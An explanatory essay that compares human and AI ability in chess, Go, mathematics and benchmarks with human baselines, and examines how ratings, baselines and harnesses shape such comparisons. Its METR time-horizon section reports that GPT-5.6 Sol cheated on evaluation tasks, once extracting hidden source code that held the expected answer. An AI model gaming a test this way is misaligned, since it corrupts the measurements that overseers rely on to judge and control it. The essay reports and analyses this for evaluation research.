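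In Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*, Chomsky regards a chess program's victory over a grandmaster as foreseeable and mostly publicity. He says a hundred grandmasters could spend years working out what to do in all sorts of circumstances, and a program built from their work would then do better than a grandmaster with half an hour to think. He says this has "no intellectual interest".

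In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, but they expected it within ten years and it took nearly 40. Chomsky attributes such programs' strength to human knowledge plus more time to apply it, which is true of only some programs. Grandmasters helped IBM prepare Deep Blue's openings and adjust how it valued positions. But AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, so Chomsky's explanation cannot account for its strength.

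A one-point margin over six games was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the machine's play in that game astonished him and other grandmasters because it slowly built an advantage and then gave him no chance to counterattack. He accused IBM of cheating, which suggests that calculation can look very much like human judgment.

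### The size of the gap

Later results leave no doubt about which side performs better. Chess players have Elo ratings, which work like the formula for ability and difficulty, with an opponent in place of a problem. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

This gives 50% for equal players, 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

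Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2,882 in 2014 is the highest official chess rating on record. In 2025 the chess program Stockfish was rated about 3,640 on CCRL, a widely used list. If the two rating scales were equivalent, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in 80 games against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because the programs on the list play only each other, so their ratings are not firmly tied to the human scale.

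### What extra time is worth

One way to find out how much of the gap is due to lack of time is to compare grandmasters' fast and slow games. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared games from a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters had less than 30 seconds a move on average, with games between the same players at about three minutes a move. They used a program to find blunders, generally moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. The players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the fast games and 5.02 in the slow ones. At 40 moves a game, a player would blunder about once in five slow games and a little more than once in four fast ones.

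The same grandmasters also played fast games blindfold, keeping the position in their heads. They made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, not reliably different from their rate when they could see the board. The difference is clearer in games from later years of the tournament, but remembering the position does not seem to be a grandmaster's main difficulty.

Gobet argues in his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, that the effect of time was small. The players had less than a sixth of the time, yet blundered only 36% more often. He would expect a larger increase if their strength came mainly from looking ahead. He thinks they rely mostly on recognising patterns, and cites Adriaan de Groot's conclusion that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Gobet also points out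 that the blunder count includes only gross mistakes, although small errors probably decide more games at this level.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, counted small errors as well as large ones. They compared 104 pairs of games from Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. In each pair, the same two grandmasters played once at about three minutes a move and once at 7.5 seconds. Players lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, compared with a program's best choice. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse in the fast games.

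Strong chess players need time to think at least as much as weaker ones do. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in skill predicted results less well as games got faster. Faster play should have increased strong players' advantage if they relied mainly on quick recognition.

Comparing quick and slow moves within a game can give the impression that thinking longer makes play worse. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* found that the moves players spent longest on were worse on average, probably because those positions were harder for them. Vidulich and Tsang also found that slow moves were generally worse in 11 world championship matches, except just before the deadline at move 40, when players had to move quickly whether or not the position was easy.

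A rough calculation suggests that extra time alone would improve a grandmaster's play only so far. When Kasparov played about six strong opponents at once, he performed about 100 points below his usual rating of 2,750. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, called the drop slight, but van Harreveld and colleagues noted that it would have taken him from first in the world to about 60th. If every sixfold increase in time added another 100 points, gaining 760 points would require between four and five years per move, and the benefit of extra time would probably shrink long before that.

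### Weeks for each move

Correspondence chess comes closest to testing this. Players send each other moves and may have days or weeks to choose each one. They can take notes, consult books and try out moves on a board. This relaxes the limits Chomsky mentions about as far as is practical.

Correspondence chess games were far from perfect before programs could help the players. Hans Berliner won the world correspondence championship that ended in 1968, winning 12 games, drawing four and losing none. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, each of the 12 players he beat made at least one losing mistake, despite having far more time than any over-the-board tournament allows.

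The International Correspondence Chess Federation now lets players use programs, and most games in recent championship finals are draws. The programs apparently prevent many of the mistakes that players used to make despite the extra time. But these results are weak evidence about human capacity, because a program is an external aid that can supply the moves as well as check them.

For a while, a person with a program could beat a stronger program. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ points to ½ at normal speed. It then lost both its correspondence games against Arno Nickel, who used less powerful programs. Nickel may have contributed some judgment that Hydra lacked, but he could also have let his programs run for a long time on each move.

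### Strong play without looking ahead

Programs get some of their strength from training, not only from calculation during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer rated every legal move and picked the one it rated highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

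In fast games against people on the website Lichess, this transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it was not simply looking up stored answers.

Looking ahead still helps a great deal. In a separate tournament between programs, AlphaZero was rated 1,992 when its network only judged positions and 2,470 when it also searched. Leela Chess Zero, a free program of similar design, rose from 2,418 to 2,858 with search. The new transformer was rated 2,299, and the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training estimates was rated 2,711. With that gap, the transformer would score only about 9% against Stockfish.

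The network still relied on calculation done in advance. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days producing the training estimates, and training compressed the results into the network. People do something similar when they study for years and then recognise a good move at a glance. A network can also look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that, in some positions, Leela's network represented the move it would make two turns later, and that interfering with this information made its play worse.

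A later network, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), matched Ruoss and colleagues' transformer with about a thirtieth of the computation. In one position, it found the only move that draws by setting up a fortress, a barrier that the stronger side cannot break through. Programs that rely on search often misjudge fortresses because they count the stronger side's extra pieces and can look many moves ahead without reaching a draw.

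*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) took a transformer trained on Stockfish 17's choices and tested it in positions very different from those in its training. The transformer consistently chose legal moves, so it had learned more than a list of familiar situations. But in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places, it was weaker than programs that search.

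### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If part of a program's strength is knowledge, people may be able to learn it. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge is already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not have:

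1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in each position with lines it had rejected as worse. Each position produces thousands of numbers inside the network, called activations. The researchers looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted sum of these numbers at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones. They treated each set of weights as a concept.
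3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It studied some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than activations from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

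Four grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, each studying three or four. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. For each concept, a grandmaster attempted four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

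| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, planning to bring it back to the grandmaster's square later. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

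Another concept prioritized active pieces and control of space over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that players' habits sometimes interfered.

The evidence that the lessons worked is suggestive but thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof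 of concept.

The grandmasters may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play strange moves, and so looked harder for them. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They had compared the student network with one trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison group of grandmasters would have helped to show whether the players had learned more than that tendency.

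If the gains are real, they count against Chomsky's explanation. AlphaZero's solutions gave the grandmasters information but no extra time or memory, so something besides a lack of time and memory must have limited them. The gains also suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, as Deutsch would expect. But the study used only concepts that had passed a test of how easily another network could learn them, so it cannot show how much of what AlphaZero learned people could learn too.

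### How people's Go changed

Go players seem to have learned from programs on a larger scale. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was unexpected, and that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human making it.

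A newer version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 the following year. He said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat that version 89–11. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and reports that no human player has exceeded 3,900.

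*Computers and chess masters* reviews how human play changed once people could use such programs themselves. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This difference is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

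Some of the improvement may be memorisation. The improvement was largest early in the game, when a player can follow a sequence learned from a program without understanding it. Shin and colleagues also found that players made more novel moves after the programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players did more than copy, although a move that is new to human games may still have come from a program.

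### Losing to a ring of stones

Strong Go programs also had a weakness that their ratings did not reveal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a leading free program. The opponent lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo detects the danger too late and loses the whole ring. The method can work even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced amateur, learned to use it without a computer and beat several top programs.

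KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained opponents could still win. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo's search made 65,536 visits per move. The extra training helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program, but KataGo still could not reliably judge rings of stones, which people can handle easily.

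KataGo would beat almost all amateurs in an ordinary game, but it appears to lack a capacity they have, which is to see when a ring of stones is in danger. More search did not remove this weakness, so a shortage of time is a poor explanation for it.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the program, because its attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of it until they found a flaw, which nobody can do to a person. People may have blind spots that a similar search would expose. But someone who had lost a ring of stones once would probably watch for it in the next game, while a network that no longer learns will keep making the same mistake.

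Ratings hide weaknesses like this because they put every player on a single scale. The opponent that beat KataGo plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so no set of ratings could correctly predict all three results. Ratings also depend on who else is playing. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was rated 2,895 on Lichess against people but only 2,299 against other programs. A high rating is therefore good evidence of how a player will do against similar opponents, but it does not show that the player can handle positions those opponents never create.

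## Benchmarks with human baselines

Unlike a chess rating, a program's score on most tests doesn't come from playing opponents. Calling a program "superhuman" on such a test means comparing its score with a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. The comparison depends heavily on which people are chosen. In 2021 OpenAI gave a set of school mathematics problems to a language model and to children aged nine to 12. The children got 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. OpenAI's researchers also said that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and the model would have looked much worse against that baseline.

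*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people provided the baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

Some news reports are vague about whether people took a test at all. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians* is about a meeting in California in May 2025, where mathematicians wrote problems for OpenAI's model o4-mini. They could earn $7,500 for each problem it could not solve, and InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports that they came up with ten such problems. The model did better than many of them expected, but the meeting produced no human score to compare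 with the model's.

### People in fourth place

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured people on tests that researchers had been using without a human baseline. The tests are for embedding models, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tasks include labelling messages by emotion, grouping articles by topic, ranking search results and rating how similar two sentences are. People averaged 77.6 out of 100, behind three of the 13 models. The best model averaged 80.1.

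The human participants were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. Two of them did each English task, and one did each task in Arabic, Danish, Norwegian or Russian. Each task had between 20 and 50 items. That is enough to reveal a large gap, but it is weak evidence of how well Arabic speakers in general would do.

Some of the models' wins came on data whose annotators disagreed. When people grouped scientific papers by topic, they agreed with each other no better than chance and scored 49.2, whereas they agreed almost perfectly on articles about cities and scored 97.6. If careful people cannot agree on an answer, a model that reproduces the official answer may only have learned the habits of whoever wrote it. But disagreement doesn't explain every win, because the best model beat the annotators by 96.4 to 87.2 on English search results, where they agreed well.

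The ranking also depends on how the results are averaged. Sixteen of the 26 results behind it are for English, where the top model beat people at all four kinds of task. But people beat that model in eight of the 14 combinations of task and language. If each combination counted equally, people would come first with 78.2, and no model would score above 73.4.

Rankings of models against each other are fragile in the same way. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined comparisons between leading models on ten public leaderboards. It checked whether the gap was large compared with its variation from task to task, whether the winner won on most tasks, and whether the ranking stayed the same after a few tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check.

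### How long people had

The ranking can also change with the time allowed, as it did in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR published in November 2024. METR gave the tasks to human experts and to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

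The 32 hours combined several separate attempts, so the figure better reflects the best result among a few experts than what one expert gains by working longer. Even so, stopping the comparison at two hours would have led to the opposite conclusion from stopping at 32.

Newer agents make better use of long working times. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, solved mathematical problems after working for 5 to 84 hours. Those problems differ too much from RE-Bench's tasks to show whether humans or agents would now be ahead on RE-Bench at 32 hours.

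Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 human competition on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, in which time was also short. About forty specialists and outstanding undergraduates formed eight teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000, and people outside the top three teams received $150 each.

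The teams averaged 19%, and o4-mini scored 22%. The model solved five questions and a typical team solved between four and five, so the difference means very little. Together, the teams solved 35% of the questions, but this combined score gives people eight attempts to the model's one. The model solved no question that all the teams missed.

Each team had less than 12 minutes per question, although its members could divide the questions. Survey respondents had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question, while the model took between five and 20 minutes on each. Epoch AI thought that people might improve substantially with more time, but no team got extra time to test this.

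Models have since far exceeded those scores. The competition drew on FrontierMath's first three tiers, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on those tiers in 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the harder fourth tier, but the competition had no questions from that tier, so it provides no human score for comparison. Astra would almost certainly beat the teams under the competition's rules, but that would not show how large its lead would be if mathematicians had months to work on the problems.

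The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* says that FrontierMath questions have short answers that are easy to grade, such as whole numbers. It argues that finding such an answer usually takes different skills from writing a proof.

### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR makes human time part of the measurement. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is its 50% time horizon. The method resembles item-response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty:

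P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how much the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 23% of tasks that take four hours. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes.

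eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the program runs. A program with a ten-hour horizon might take minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

The human times depend on whom METR timed. In its 2025 paper on the method, METR reported that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in some software. A task that took those contractors ten hours might therefore take a maintainer two hours or less. This means a program that can do a skilled newcomer's day of work can still perform far worse than someone who knows the code.

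A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate changes enormously with the treatment of such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
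|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Someone who defines capability as observed success would accept the 270-hour figure. Harding and Sharadin, who count only genuine attempts at a task, would exclude attempts that involved cheating. But that removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR's usual rule is reasonable for judging whether a model did what it was asked, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

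### Counting actions instead of hours

ARC-AGI-3 avoids human hours by counting actions. It consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. For each level that a program completes, the score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the program took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a program that takes 100 actions where the human figure is ten, and so scores 1%. A program that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

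*VISTA* (2026) describes how scores on individual levels combine. An unfinished level scores zero, and each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. In a game of five levels, a program that matched people on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed.

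ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that every participant solved every game they tried. If a game counts as solvable when at least one person has finished it, the 100% is like the 35% in the FrontierMath competition, which credited people with every problem that any team solved. The human figure for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete that level, so a typical participant would probably score below 100%.

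Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that they fit in the context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
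|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found that Sol scored much higher when its reasoning was preserved and its histories were condensed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol completed all six levels with both settings on, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

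The Provider Adapter doesn't tell the model anything about the games. It preserves what the model has worked out for itself, as paper does for a person doing long multiplication, so Astra's lower score partly reflects an incidental limit. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with the people who played the games, since they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Neither harness exactly matches the conditions people played under, since they had no scratch pad.

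The program may also have trouble with the format, because it usually receives a grid of numbers where people see a coloured picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This clear lead in performance matters because the games were unfamiliar. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

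But the score does not measure how much a player thinks between actions. The participants had about ten minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took. They had reason to press a button to see what it did, when someone with more time might have stopped to think. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

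A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this problem in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. One way to avoid it is to test systems on unsolved problems.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, hundreds of which remain unsolved. In 2026 AI companies announced solutions to several of them, along with other open problems. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that such evidence was not systematic. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra in August, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not saying how many other problems the model had tried or how much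 people had guided it. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* had reported that a database of attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1 or 2%.

Finding an existing solution can also be mistaken for discovering a new one. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

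FrontierMath Erdős was a response to these objections. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. The benchmark consists of 68 statements of these problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement without human help, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

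Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch had underestimated Astra's prices, so the model could spend nearly twice the limit. With the extra budget, it solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score.

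Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

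These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three each, and solved none. Three failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt. Astra needed luck or repeated attempts to solve problems 548 and 571.

The Lean requirement may also hide some ability. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a result that the paper could cite.

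The score of two soon understated what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October. Many of these came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which did not follow the benchmark's rules.

Astra does much better on problems that mathematicians have already solved. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven for a total of $36, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine for $1,888. Expert reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

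The organisers of both tests chose problems according to whether people had already solved them, which fixed the human score in advance. People had solved none of Bloom's 68 problems and all ten of First Proof's. Neither test can therefore show whether Astra or the world's mathematicians would solve more problems from a sample chosen without regard to whether people had solved them. The same difficulty arose when researchers chose fragments of photographs according to what people could recognise.

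### What a new proof shows about capacity

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers can be. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*.

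No person had reached this result in 95 years, so Astra outperformed everyone who had worked on the problem. Whether it has a capacity they lack depends on why they failed.

Many mathematicians see a major change. A model disproved the conjecture about distances in May 2026, and Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof "has come close" to the standard of this one, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Bloom, who had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, calls the solutions to three famous ones a watershed, but says that many of the others solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

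There are ordinary reasons why people might miss a proof they are capable of finding, such as not trying very hard or trying to prove something false. Erdős expected the conjecture about distances to be true, and some people think his authority sent others in the wrong direction.

The same applies to programs. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that showing a new model is more capable requires showing that older models could not do the same, and reports that a mathematician got a publicly available model to reproduce the disproof. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that two other models could also prove one of Astra's ten results. Perhaps nobody had asked these models before. But by the time someone did, people knew that a solution existed and what the answer was, which makes finding a proof much easier. The controlled run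 is better evidence of a difference between models, because all five were given the same problems and only Astra solved any.

People had decades to solve problem 548 and already had the technique that eventually solved it, so a lack of time in the usual sense is a poor explanation for their failure. The problem asks for a proof that any network of points and lines with enough lines must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed it in 1962, and mathematicians proved many special cases over the following decades. Astra found a proof in 20 hours. The proof, which Bloom calls "surprisingly short and elegant", uses the standard technique of counting the same collection of arrangements in two ways.

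Knowledge may have mattered more. Astra had access to 476,000 mathematics papers, besides whatever it had learned in training. A person reading one paper an hour, full time, would need well over 200 years to read them all. However, access to the papers made no difference to models' success on a similar benchmark. Astra may instead try ideas in a different order from people, or try many more of them in an hour. The first is closer to what Bostrom calls quality and the second to what he calls speed, but a reader cannot tell from a finished proof which one led to it.

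Daniel Litt, a mathematician who checked the disproof about distances for OpenAI, called it the one interesting result that AI had produced autonomously by then. He has also said that in his own work, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. A benchmark that supplies the statement to prove does not test that discovery, so even a perfect score on Bloom's 68 problems would not show that a program could have come up with Erdős's questions.

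The results so far also don't show that people cannot understand what Astra found. While studying the disproof of problem 1, Bloom restated it using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found that version more natural. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it and work out how it relates to what they already knew.
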